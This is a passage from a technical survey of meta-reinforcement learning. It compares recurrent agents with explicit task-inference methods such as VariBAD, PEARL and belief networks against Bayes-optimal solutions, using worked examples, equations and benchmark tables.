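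For long horizons, it is often enough for the prior to give the true task some small probability. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this helps little in meta-learning, where the agent has only a short time in each task. If the prior gives the true task no probability at all, the posterior can be undefined. For example, if a robot's prior allows only rewards of 1 or 0 from any oven, and an oven gives 0.7, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. A trained network will still produce some action, but none of these theorems limits how bad that action can be.

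An agent that meets many tasks in succession can estimate the prior as it goes. Zhou, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL*, prove what this achieves for a form of posterior sampling. They assume that the value of each action is a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights for each task come from one Gaussian distribution. Their benchmark is the same kind of agent with the true distribution given to it. If only the average weights are unknown, the total shortfall from this benchmark over $K'$ tasks is at most of the order of

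$$H^4 S^{3/2} \sqrt{A N K'},$$

up to logarithms, once $K'$ exceeds roughly $H^2$. The shortfall per task then falls as $1/\sqrt{K'}$. If the agent also has to learn how much the weights vary, $N^3$ replaces $N$, and the improvement over an agent without a learned prior starts only after about $N^2 H^2$ tasks.

The paper's simulation of a shop that recommends products has 200 episodes of 5 steps per customer, so $N^2H^2$ is a million. But in a run with 100 customers, the agent matched the benchmark after a brief exploration phase, even though neither the features nor the Gaussian assumption fitted exactly. An agent without a learned prior had 32% more regret.

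The benchmark itself is not Bayes-optimal, so an agent could match it perfectly and still explore badly, as posterior sampling does with three dinners in the oven problem. (The value of the oven is also either 1 or 0, which no Gaussian describes well.)

### Data that cannot separate the tasks

All the results so far apply to a learner that can interact with its training tasks. Sometimes a learner has only a fixed set of records from other agents. In *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar (2021) identified a problem with such data, which they call MDP ambiguity.

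Suppose a separate robot was trained in each of the two-cabinet kitchens, and we have a log of what each robot did after training. The logs show the robots finding the pan behind the left door in left-hand kitchens and behind the right door in right-hand kitchens. The kitchens may differ, or every kitchen may have a pan behind both doors and the robots may have learned different habits. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and we could not tell which is right by collecting more logs of the same kind.

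If every door hides a pan, the agent doesn't need to remember anything. If the kitchens differ, it should switch doors after a failure, but the logs contain no failures. The logs don't show which case is true, because each robot's choice of door depended on its task, and no state and action where the tasks differ appears in both robots' logs.

Dorfman and colleagues propose one remedy for tasks that differ only in their rewards, provided the reward functions of the training tasks are available. The learner takes a log from one kitchen and recalculates its rewards as if it came from another. Opening the left door in a right-hand kitchen then earns 0, which removes the ambiguity. If the dynamics also differ, recalculating rewards is not enough, and someone has to collect data by trying the same actions in different tasks.

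Limited training data can also make a fully observed problem partially observed. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) consider problems in which the agent sees the whole state, including everything that distinguishes one task from another. An agent with unlimited training data would need no memory, but with a limited sample, several models of the world fit everything the agent has seen, and in a new task it does not know which is correct. They call the resulting decision problem an epistemic POMDP, because the partial observability comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge.

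Suppose that in all 20 training kitchens the pan was in the cabinet nearer the window, which was also the taller one. In a new kitchen, the taller cabinet is the one farther from the window. The robot can see both features, but it could not have learned from its training which one predicts where the pan is. It should open one door and, if the pan is not there, open the other. A memoryless policy that was perfect in training may keep opening the same wrong door forever.

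Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must name the object in a picture and may keep guessing until it is right. The best policy on training pictures is to give the known answer at once, but on a new picture the agent should rule out each wrong guess and try the next most likely label. This suggests another reason why the language models of Jiang and colleagues might benefit from remembering failed attempts at Sokoban. A model that understands the game imperfectly can learn from a failure even though nothing about the board is hidden.

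### What the proofs imply for trained networks

Some of these results hold for any learner, however large its network. If two explanations assign the same probability to all the available data, training on that data cannot distinguish them. Likewise, the evidence an agent has seen at test time limits how quickly it can recognise its task. When two tasks differ only in whether an action moves the agent left with probability 0.6 or 0.4, even an ideal observer needs dozens of steps to be reasonably sure which task it faces, so a trained agent that is still uncertain after ten steps may have learned well.

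Lower bounds on learning show only that no algorithm succeeds on every family of tasks in a certain class. The proofs use families like the safe or the binary numbers, which are constructed so that experience with one task or action is useless for the next. Experience in one kitchen, by contrast, helps in the next. A language model also starts with much knowledge of which tasks are plausible, whereas the theorems assume a learner that must be prepared for any family in the class.

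The upper bounds are no better as forecasts. Chen and colleagues' algorithm needs a polynomial number of meta-episodes, of the order of $L^2S^4A^2(H^+)^4/\varepsilon^2$. With 10 tasks, 10 states, 4 actions, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is roughly $10^{25}$, even without the unknown constants. The guarantees for finite samples of tasks also concern policies that are exactly optimal for their training objective. Gradient descent on a network finds a different policy, which may be worse because the search stopped early. Tamar and colleagues note that it may also generalise better, since approximate optimisation often has an effect similar to their penalty. To find out how close a particular network comes to the optimum, we have to compare it with the exact solution of a problem small enough to solve.

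## Trained agents compared with exactly solved problems

Bandits are the easiest place to make this comparison. A bandit has only one state, so the belief reduces to a tally of successes and failures for each lever. If the levers are independent and the run is endless and discounted, the optimal policy is simple too. Each lever has a number, its Gittins index, which depends only on its own tally, and the best choice is always the lever with the highest index. The index is the certain reward per pull at which an agent would be indifferent between trying the lever and never touching it. For an oven that is good with probability $p$, it is

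$$\frac{p}{1 - \gamma(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 4/7$ this comes to 0.5, the reward from the hob, which agrees with the threshold found earlier.

### Bandits and random MDPs

Duan and colleagues trained their recurrent agent on bandits with 5, 10 or 50 levers. Each lever's chance of giving a reward of 1 was drawn independently between 0 and 1, and the agent had 10, 100 or 500 pulls. They tested every combination on 1,000 new bandits against several hand-designed methods, including the Gittins index, Thompson sampling (posterior sampling for bandits) and a greedy rule that always pulls the lever with the best record so far. The Bayesian methods were given the true distribution of bandits. The oracle's total in the table is calculated from the average reward probability of the best of $k$ such levers, which is $k/(k+1)$.

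| Pulls | Levers | Greedy | Thompson | Gittins | Recurrent agent | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 50 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 83.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 90.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 98.0 |
| 500 | 5 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 | 416.7 |
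| 500 | 10 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.8 | 432.5 | 454.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 | 490.2 |

With 10 pulls, the agent does slightly better than the Gittins index. However, the index is optimal for an endless discounted run, not for 10 pulls, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it, so the result doesn't show that the agent beats the optimal policy. Ten pulls are also a poor test of exploration, since the greedy rule does as well as the index.

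The 100-pull results are more informative because the greedy rule is 3.5 to 7.2 behind the index, while the recurrent agent stays within 0.7 of it. With 500 pulls, the agent is behind the index in all three settings. In the 50-lever setting, its regret is about 51, nearly twice the index's 26.

The network might be unable to represent so long a strategy, or training might have failed to find it. To test which, Duan and colleagues used supervised learning to train the same architecture to copy the choices of the Gittins index. The resulting network did as well as the Gittins index on new bandits. They concluded that the architecture was adequate and that the outer reinforcement learning algorithm was the bottleneck.

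Another test of the agent used random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal policy for a problem of this size, so the references were other learning algorithms, including posterior sampling and methods that favour rarely tried actions. Over 10 episodes the agent earned a reward of 156.2, against 150.2 for the best reference. It was still slightly ahead over 50 episodes, with 936.1 against 930.7, but over 100 episodes it earned 1913.7, against 1973.9 for an optimistic form of posterior sampling.

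Duan and colleagues attribute the early lead to aggressive exploitation. An MDP of this kind has too many unknowns to estimate in ten episodes, and an agent trained directly for ten episodes learns to stop exploring sooner and use what it has found. They put the number of unknowns at 140. A direct count gives 500 (450 free transition probabilities and 50 mean rewards), which strengthens their point, because ten episodes supply only 100 steps of experience. They suggest that the later deficit arises because the outer learning problem becomes harder as the meta-episode gets longer.

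The discount may also have contributed, although this is an inference from their settings and they did not test it. They trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ in both experiments, which gives weight to roughly the next 100 steps. The 500th pull of a bandit then counts for less than a hundredth of the first, and the longest runs in the random MDPs last 1,000 steps. The scores are undiscounted totals, so an agent that was optimal under the training objective would explore too little for such long runs. The imitation test cannot rule this out, because copying the Gittins index removes both the reinforcement learning and the discounted objective.

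### A search that spans two episodes

In the hidden-goal grid of Zintgraf and colleagues, counting cells shows how the Bayes-optimal agent can match the oracle from the second episode on. The grid is five by five, the agent starts in a corner, and the goal is equally likely to be in any cell not close to the start. If that excludes the corner and the three cells touching it, 21 candidates remain.

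An episode lasts 15 steps. The first step always lands on an excluded cell, so the agent can check at most 14 candidates and must leave at least 7 unchecked. A shortest path to the opposite corner that follows two edges of the grid passes through exactly 7 candidates. The agent can therefore search so that all the unchecked cells lie on one such path. If it has not found the goal by the reset, it follows that path in the second episode and reaches the goal as quickly as the oracle would. The best route in the first episode thus depends on which cells the agent can check in few steps in the second.

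Averaged over 20 training runs, VariBAD matched the oracle from the third episode, one later than the Bayes-optimal agent and three earlier than posterior sampling. Zintgraf and colleagues found that it learned the exact Bayes-optimal search in 4 of the 20 runs, while a plain recurrent agent never did. In the remaining runs, both agents were nearly optimal, but the cells they left for the second episode did not all lie on a shortest path.

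Such a mistake hardly affects the average return, so an exact solution and a nearly exact one have almost identical curves of average return. Each step on the goal earns 1 and each step elsewhere loses 0.1, so arriving two steps late lowers the return by 2.2. If this happens for only one of the 21 goals, the average return falls by about 0.1, while the oracle earns about 11 per episode.

Zintgraf and colleagues trained the agents on meta-episodes of four 15-step episodes, or 60 steps in total. (The main text misprints the total as 45, but the appendix has it right.) When they ran the agents for six episodes, the plain recurrent agent's return dropped after the fourth and VariBAD's did not. They suspect that the recurrent agent's 128-number memory becomes unstable beyond the length it was trained on.

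### Situations where good rules disagree

A more sensitive test is to examine individual decisions, particularly those where the optimal policy and a simpler rule differ. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) ran such a test on transformers in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, have no recurrent memory and process their whole history at every step.

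In this problem, one of four targets is correct, and the agent does not know which. It can consult six tools, each of which returns one of three results with probabilities that depend on the target. Each consultation adds a penalty. The agent can name a target at any point, which ends the run. If the answer is right, it earns a reward discounted by the total penalty so far. In the terms used here, the target is the task and the meta-episode is a single episode. The agent does not see the reward until the run is over, so all its evidence comes from the tools.

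This problem is small enough to solve exactly by working backwards over beliefs. Wu and colleagues compared the solution with the "knowledge gradient", a rule that chooses each consultation as if it were the last. The four targets form two pairs. One tool gives evidence about which pair is correct, and other, specialist tools help to choose within a particular pair. The knowledge gradient can undervalue the first tool, because much of that tool's value comes from showing which specialist to consult next.

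Wu and colleagues trained transformers on the final reward alone and tested them on 1,024 histories for which the exact solution and the one-step rule have clear but different best actions. The transformers agreed with the exact solution in 88.7% of cases and with the one-step rule in 8.1%. Wu and colleagues also used a broader set of histories, on each of which at least two of four candidate rules (these two and two others) differed noticeably. Excluding near-ties, the transformers chose the optimal action on 96.9% of this set.

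When Wu and colleagues rewarded each consultation for the immediate progress it brought, the result reversed. On the same 1,024 histories, the transformers now agreed with the one-step rule in 86.5% of cases and with the exact solution in 11.4%. They also varied the discount factor on credit for later progress, and the agents switched from the one-step rule to the exact solution between 0.5 and 0.7. Cutting off credit at resets in the saucepan kitchen has the same effect.

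Wu and colleagues also tested the agents with higher limits than the two to four consultations allowed in training. The agents' average reward fell 0.019 short of the optimum with a limit of six, and 0.028 short with a limit of eight. For comparison, the exact solution earned 0.770 on a sample of tasks and the one-step rule earned 0.716. But few runs became long. With a limit of six, the agents went beyond four consultations in 5% of runs, and the optimal policy did so in 8%. The agents therefore extrapolated well when they had to, but stopped a little too early.

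This problem is easier than ordinary meta-reinforcement learning in one respect, because the prompt states the prior over targets and the probabilities for every tool, both of which vary from run to run. The transformer has to learn how to update a belief and plan with it, but unlike Duan and colleagues' agent, it does not also have to learn a task distribution from experience.

### What the memory holds

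To act optimally, an agent must keep enough information from its history. Alver and Precup propose that a recurrent agent keeps this information as a belief about the task. To test this, they built a control agent whose memory is cleared at every reset. From the second episode on, this agent is told which task it faces, so it does not need to remember earlier episodes.

Alver and Precup compared the two agents on the two-lever bandit and the corridor described earlier. In the bandit, both earned 9.5 out of 10. In the corridor, both needed 15.5 steps on average, and their learning curves were also similar. Alver and Precup write that such a match lets them "safely conclude" that the recurrent agent's memory acts as a belief state.

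This claim goes further than the experiment supports. In both problems, a single episode reveals which task the agent faces, so the belief is already 0 or 1 at the first reset. An agent that had stored "left was rewarded" would make the same choices as one that had stored a probability of 1. The experiment shows that the information the agent carries across a reset is as useful as the task's identity, but not what form that information takes. The agents were also tested on the same two tasks they were trained on, so they never had to infer anything about an unfamiliar one.

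When rewards are random, agents can differ in which histories their memories distinguish. Suppose a lever gives a reward, fails and gives another reward in one run, and in another run fails and then gives two rewards. A Bayesian agent that stores tallies is in the same state after both runs, but a network may be in two different states and still pull the same lever.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared both behaviour and internal states with known solutions. They trained recurrent networks on ten prediction problems, such as estimating the bias of a coin, and on four two-lever bandits, all 20 steps long. In behaviour the trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian solutions. Ten training runs that differed early on all converged to nearly the same policy. (For the bandits, the standard was again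 the Gittins index, which is not exactly optimal for a run of 20 steps.)

For the internal states they borrowed the notion of simulation from theoretical computer science. Let $g(x, s)$ be the state that an agent enters after input $x$ in state $s$, and $f(x, s)$ its output. Agent $A$ can simulate agent $B$ if some fixed translation $\phi$ from $B$'s states to $A$'s satisfies

$$\phi\big(g_B(x, s)\big) = g_A\big(x, \phi(s)\big), \qquad f_B(x, s) = f_A\big(x, \phi(s)\big).$$

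The first condition requires translated states to keep matching the other agent's states as new inputs arrive, and the second requires them to produce the same outputs. If each agent can simulate the other, the two are computationally equivalent. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to serve as $\phi$ in each direction, then measured the errors in the states and outputs.

The Bayesian agent simulated the trained networks well, but the reverse often failed. When Mikulik and colleagues translated a Bayesian state into a network state, the network's output could be wrong. This is probably because the network's state retains the order of events, which the Bayesian agent's tally omits. A translation can give each tally only one network state, so it fails wherever the network has different states for histories that the Bayesian agent treats alike. Mikulik and colleagues note that training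 does not penalise a network for keeping this superfluous detail.

In the bandits, recovering the Bayesian state from an untrained control network with random weights was often about as easy as recovering it from a trained one. Random weights probably map each history to a different point in a memory of 512 numbers, and $\phi$ can then compute the tally from that point. Recovering a belief from an agent's memory is therefore weak evidence that the agent computed it, since the memory may only preserve the history from which $\phi$ infers the belief.

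*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to harder problems: bandits whose payoffs change, a cart that must find a hidden goal, and several versions of the Tiger problem, in which an agent can give up some reward to listen before choosing between two doors. Plain recurrent agents came close to the optimal return in most of these problems, but their internal states again failed to match the Bayesian ones in both directions.

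The agents failed in two cases. One was the hardest Tiger problem, where the tiger can change doors and listening is unreliable. The other was a bandit with 11 levers. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays a tenth of the good lever's number, so a payment of 0.3 means that lever 3 is the good one. On average, an agent that pulls the eleventh lever first earns 4.45 less than one that knows the good lever from the start, while an agent that tries the ordinary levers one by one earns 18 less.

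The recurrent agent learned to pull the informative lever first, but it then failed to use the answer consistently because it had not learned what each of the ten results meant. Another agent had the same architecture plus networks that predict observations and rewards. Those predictions alone trained its memory, and the reinforcement learning algorithm trained only the policy that reads the memory. This agent solved both problems. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that reward alone had not given the first agent a good enough representation of its history.

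A good representation does not guarantee good decisions either. Wu and colleagues used a linear map to recover the posterior over targets from their transformers, with similar errors whether training had rewarded the final answer or immediate progress. Yet the two kinds of agent chose differently in most of the cases where the exact solution and the one-step rule differ. Both apparently had the posterior available, and the training reward determined how they used it.

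Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, tested for a belief without looking inside the network at all. Their transformers did not train on the total reward of a meta-episode. They learned from records of many bandits to predict each bandit's best lever, a method that in theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, produces posterior sampling. Any posterior sampler for these bandits must have two properties, and both are visible in its choices:

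- Its choice probabilities depend on the history only through the tally, or the corresponding summary for other kinds of reward. Reordering the history must not change them.
- Its choice probabilities must not drift on average. In the oven problem the belief is 0.3 before the first trial and afterwards 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which again averages 0.3. A posterior sampler uses the oven with a probability equal to its belief, so the same holds for its choices.

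The standard transformers violated the first property in every test. A version built to ignore order passed the reordering test by construction, but its choices still changed when Chen and colleagues replaced individual rewards without changing the summary. To test the second property, they needed transformers that could also predict rewards and so simulate the rest of a run. These failed all but 2 of the tests. One of them, which had learned to continue the records of a Thompson sampler, closely matched that sampler's regret on Gaussian bandits but failed both tests.

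These results rule out exact posterior sampling, but they don't show how large the errors are. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect very small differences. Some of the altered histories were also unusual, such as a run sorted so that its rewards steadily increase, which would almost never have occurred in training. A network could be close to Bayesian on ordinary histories and still fail on these.

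The second property is also specific to posterior sampling. A Bayes-optimal robot with three dinners ahead of it uses the oven with probability 1 at the first dinner and 0.3 at the second, so its choices drift. A network trained successfully on total reward should therefore fail this test. A Bayes-optimal agent should also have the first property, as long as the number of steps left is the same and no two actions are tied for best.

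## Plain memory against explicit inference of the task

Recurrent agents trained only on reward can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour without keeping a recognisable belief in their memory. Researchers disagree about whether to build a belief into the agent anyway.

One view is that meta-reinforcement learning is a POMDP like any other, so a network with memory and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm should be enough. Another is that a good design should use this POMDP's special structure. Only the task is hidden, and it never changes within a meta-episode, so evidence about it accumulates and stays valid. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore give their agent a description of the task that is fixed over time, whereas methods for general POMDPs track a hidden state that keeps changing.

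Both views of the problem are correct, and they imply the same optimal behavior because the belief keeps everything useful in the history. A benchmark can therefore show only which design trains better on its tasks with a given amount of experience.

### Four ways to build the agent

RL², the recurrent agent of Duan and colleagues, uses one network both to remember and to act. The network is trained only on reward, so it learns to record that an oven is bad only because meta-episodes in which it kept that information happened to earn more. This signal is weak if the information becomes useful hundreds of steps later. The advantage is that training doesn't push the network to remember anything useless, such as the colour of the kitchen walls.

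**A belief network trained on labels.** Humplik and colleagues add a second network whose only job is to infer the task. During training the simulator knows which task it drew, and the belief network learns to predict this label from the history by minimising

$$-\log b_\theta(M \mid h_t).$$

A network can learn the correct belief from task labels, so nobody has to compute it. In the oven kitchen, 30% of the labels are "good" before the first dinner, so a network that outputs $b$ as the probability of "good" has an expected loss of $-0.3\log b - 0.7\log(1-b)$, which is smallest at $b = 0.3$. In general, the true task is a random draw from the exact posterior given the history, so a flexible enough network approaches that posterior during training. The agent doesn't need the labels at test time.

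The policy receives the state and the belief network's last hidden layer, which holds more information than the network's output. When Humplik and colleagues instead gave the policy samples from the belief, it performed worse. They also stopped the reinforcement learning loss from changing the belief network, so that the two kinds of training would not interfere with each other.

**VariBAD.** Zintgraf and colleagues' method needs no labels. It consists of three parts:

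- The *encoder* is a recurrent network that reads the history and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over a short vector $m$, which stands for the task. In their experiments $m$ has five numbers.
- The *decoder* takes a sample of $m$ and predicts the reward and next state for every step of the meta-episode, including steps that have not happened yet.
- The *policy* receives the state together with the Gaussian's mean and spread.

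At each step $t$, training pushes up the quantity

$$\text{ELBO}_t = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\big),$$

where $\tau$ contains all the states and rewards of the meta-episode and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term favours vectors from which the decoder can predict well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and it discourages the encoder from changing its mind without good reason. The whole expression is an evidence lower bound. It never exceeds the log-probability that the model, starting from its previous belief, gives to what actually happened.

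Predicting the future matters because an encoder could reproduce the past by storing it. After a burnt dinner, VariBAD's encoder has to produce a vector from which the decoder can predict that the same oven would also burn the tenth dinner. At test time, the encoder and the policy run without the decoder.

Unlike Humplik and colleagues' loss, this bound does not always favour the exact belief. Suppose $m$ could take only two values, "good oven" and "bad oven", and the decoder gave probability 0.99 to the matching result of one future oven dinner. After a dinner on the hob, the correct belief in a good oven is still 0.3, but the bound is highest if the encoder gives it a probability of about 0.06. The bound averages log-probabilities, which penalises confident wrong predictions heavily, so the encoder does better by giving the likelier task too much probability. VariBAD can avoid this because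 the decoder also learns, and it can use some values of $m$ to mean "not known yet" and predict a good dinner with probability 0.3 for those. The vector then describes what the agent knows, rather than a particular task. This may be why the decoder's reward predictions matched the correct prior in the hidden-goal grid.

**PEARL.** Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. It breaks the history into separate transitions $c_i = (s, a, r, s')$. A network turns each one into a Gaussian over a task vector $z$, and the belief is their product:

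$$q(z \mid c_1, \ldots, c_n) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Psi(z \mid c_i).$$

PEARL is a learned form of posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one $z$ from this belief for each episode. The reinforcement learning loss also trains the network that produces the Gaussians.

A product with one factor per transition ignores the order of the transitions. If every task is an MDP, this loses no information, because the exact belief is also such a product. Zintgraf and colleagues call the product restrictive because it treats transitions as independent. As Humplik and colleagues point out, this restriction matters when the tasks themselves are partially observable.

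You and Kurniawati identify a different flaw. The exact posterior contains the prior once, but PEARL's product has no separate factor for it, so each transition's Gaussian has to include a share of the prior. Suppose ovens differ in how hot they run, with a prior variance of 1, and each dinner gives a reading of the temperature with an error variance of 1. After $n$ dinners, the inverse variance of the belief should be $n + 1$. Each of the $n$ Gaussians must then contribute $1 + 1/n$, which is 2 for one dinner and 1.01 for a hundred. A network that takes one transition at a time as input cannot produce both values, because its output cannot depend on $n$.

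| Method | What trains the memory or belief | What the policy receives | Task identity needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | reward | the memory itself | no |
| Humplik and colleagues | predicting the task's label | a layer of the belief network, usually with a memory of its own | yes |
| VariBAD | predicting past and future rewards and states | mean and spread of a Gaussian | no |
| PEARL | reward | one sample, kept for an episode | yes, to sort stored data by task |

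Removing VariBAD's decoder and its training objective gives RL², as Zintgraf and colleagues note. The main practical difference is therefore whether the memory is trained to predict or to maximize reward.

### VariBAD's tests on simulated robots

Zintgraf and colleagues compared these designs on four families of tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In two, a four-legged "ant" or a two-legged "cheetah" had to run either forwards or backwards, so each of these families contained only two tasks. In the third, the cheetah had to run at an unknown speed. In the fourth, the physical parameters of a walking robot varied. Each episode lasted 200 steps. They trained VariBAD and RL² to maximise reward over two episodes and averaged the test results over five training runs.

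Only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. VariBAD came close to an oracle's performance even though its first episode included some exploration. PEARL started to do well only in the third episode, and two gradient-based methods derived from MAML needed still more experience in each new task.

Posterior sampling explains only part of PEARL's delay. When the cheetah's task is to run either forwards or backwards, the rewards from one episode are enough to identify the direction, so an exact posterior sampler might run the wrong way in the first episode but not in the second. PEARL sometimes ran the wrong way in both, so either its learned belief was inaccurate or the agent did not use the first episode's evidence in time.

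PEARL learned from far fewer steps because it uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that can reuse experience collected by older versions of the policy. VariBAD used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm that learns only from recent experience. On the cheetah's direction tasks, Zintgraf and colleagues roughly estimate 24 hours of training for PEARL, 48 for VariBAD and 60 for RL². PEARL even slightly outperformed the oracle in later episodes, which was possible because the oracle was a network trained with PPO, not a perfect policy. Evidently, both the learning algorithm and the method of inference affected the scores.

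The comparison between VariBAD and RL² is closer to a controlled one. RL² earned less on the cheetah's direction tasks and learned more slowly and less stably. On the speed tasks, its performance sometimes fell after the reset. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that once the cheetah is running at the right speed, the agent can read the task from that speed, which is part of the visible state, and no longer has to remember it. The reset then stops the cheetah, and that information is lost. VariBAD's encoder must keep describing the task because the decoder needs that description. They also concede that the drop might come from details of their implementation, since earlier work with a different memory-based agent did not find it.

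Two details make it harder to credit VariBAD's success to a full belief about the task. In all four families, its decoder predicted only rewards, and this less complete model of the task worked better than one that also predicted states, even for the walking robots, whose dynamics differed between tasks. Also, VariBAD and the oracle got worse on the walking robots late in training, so Zintgraf and colleagues tested the versions from halfway through. They mention this choice only for these two methods, and it could favour VariBAD if the others were not also tested at their halfway point.

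### What the labels contribute

Humplik and colleagues kept more of the design constant. Their baseline was a recurrent agent much like RL², and in most experiments it used the same off-policy algorithm as the agent with a belief network. In four families of simulated movement tasks with sparse or noisy rewards, the agent whose belief network learned from task descriptions outperformed every agent without such training.

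This comparison does not isolate the value of an explicit belief, because the winning agent also had more information in training. Humplik and colleagues came closer by testing an agent that learned from the same labels but had no separate belief network. The label-prediction loss directly trained the memory of the policy and of the value estimate. This agent did worse than the one with a belief network, so the labels helped more when a separate network learned from them, although that network also made the agent larger.

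In the hardest test, a rolling robot must visit tiles on a nine-tile grid in a hidden order. The robot earns a reward each time it gets further through the sequence than before, and a mistake switches off the tiles it has lit. It must remember successes and failures from more than 100 steps earlier. Of the 704 possible sequences, 90% were used for training and the rest for validation. Here too, a separate belief network worked better than training the policy's own memory on the labels.

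Humplik and colleagues also varied the label to be predicted. Predicting the sequence itself worked best, but predicting an arbitrary number assigned to each training task still helped, as did predicting the action of an expert trained on that task. The expert's action shows what to do in the current situation but need not identify the task, so a training signal for memory can be useful without fully describing the hidden state.

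An information bottleneck, which adds noise to a network's internal signal and penalises it for passing on too much detail, also mattered in both kinds of agent. Off-policy training fits the belief network to stored data that differ from what the current policy encounters, and the bottleneck reduced the resulting errors. It was essential for learning the tile task efficiently. An agent without a belief network can also use a bottleneck, so a comparison in which only one agent had it would be weak evidence about explicit inference.

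### Stronger recurrent agents

In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2022) argued that earlier studies had compared specialised methods with poorly designed recurrent agents. Their own agent had no explicit belief and learned off-policy, using separate recurrent networks for the policy and the value estimate, with carefully chosen inputs and history lengths. They tested it on 21 environments from work on six specialised methods, some of them for meta-reinforcement learning. It learned faster and reached better final performance than the specialised methods in 18 of the 21 environments.

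This is good evidence that a recurrent agent's poor score can have causes other than the limits of plain memory. It is weaker evidence that explicit inference is useless, because careful tuning might have improved the specialised methods too.

*Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* took up the dispute a year later, when the evidence that plain recurrent agents perform well was limited and contradicted by earlier work. It confirmed that they can perform strongly, but found that adding a hypernetwork was crucial. An ordinary policy network receives the memory as an extra input, whereas a hypernetwork turns the memory into the weights of the policy network, so a different memory can produce an entirely different mapping from states to actions. This is plausibly useful for a cheetah that must run forwards in one task and backwards in another. Recurrent agents with hypernetworks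 performed best of all the methods tested, including specialised ones.

The hypernetwork result suggests that RL² may perform worse than VariBAD partly because its policy uses the contents of its memory poorly. A test of explicit inference should therefore give both agents the same kind of policy network, learning algorithm and tuning effort, and vary only the objective that trains the memory.

### New kinds of task belief

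Work from 2025 and 2026 has continued to develop methods that infer explicit beliefs about the task. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* introduced CRAFT, whose encoder sees only states and rewards. Leaving out the actions is meant to separate task inference from the policy, and would allow training on human demonstrations recorded without actions. On ML10, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm trains on ten manipulation tasks and is tested on five new ones, the paper reports that CRAFT adapts faster than other methods that infer a task representation.

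But leaving out actions generally makes inference depend more on the policy. With the two cabinets, an agent that does not know which door it opened has to guess from its own habits, so two agents with identical records should hold different beliefs if their habits differ. CRAFT's encoder therefore relies on the assumption that states and rewards reveal what matters about the action. This is reasonable for a robot arm, whose movement shows roughly what the agent did, but it fails for the cabinets.

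Zhang and Qian (2025), in *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use similarities between tasks. Their method, SimBelief, learns one task description by reconstructing past experience, much as VariBAD does but without predicting the future. It learns a second description in which the distance between tasks $i$ and $j$ should match

$$|R_i - R_j| + W_2(T_i, T_j) + \|I_i - I_j\|_1 .$$

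Here $R$ is the predicted reward, $T$ the predicted next state and $I$ the action the model infers from two successive states. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become the other. The policy receives a combination of both descriptions.

Zhang and Qian tested SimBelief on six families of tasks, most with sparse rewards, using three training runs. It adapted better than PEARL, VariBAD, RL² and two methods designed for difficult exploration. They attribute the result to what the agent learns about similar tasks, because success in one task can help it in others.

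That account doesn't explain how the agent finds its first success. Suppose a robot arm must find a hidden goal, and tasks differ only in where the goal is. Until the agent has reached a goal in some task, it sees the same rewards and dynamics in all of them. The distance above is then zero for every pair of tasks, so the similarity objective can't distinguish them. SimBelief also learns with SAC, which can train on a rare success many times, whereas VariBAD's robot experiments used PPO, which soon discards it. This might explain part of SimBelief's advantage over VariBAD, but it can't explain the advantage over PEARL, which also uses SAC. The comparisons didn't include the off-policy recurrent agent of Ni and colleagues or a recurrent hypernetwork.

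You and Kurniawati replace the learned encoder with an exact calculation. In their method, GLiBRL, a network shared by all tasks turns each transition into a list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features plus noise. Only the weights differ between tasks. If $C$ holds the features of the transitions so far, $\mathbf{r}$ the rewards, and the prior is a standard Gaussian around zero, the expected weights are

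$$\bar{w} = (C^\top C + I)^{-1} C^\top \mathbf{r}.$$

The method treats dynamics in the same way. It does not need VariBAD's approximate bound, and the order of the transitions does not matter. The calculation is exact for this linear model, but the model may not describe the tasks well.

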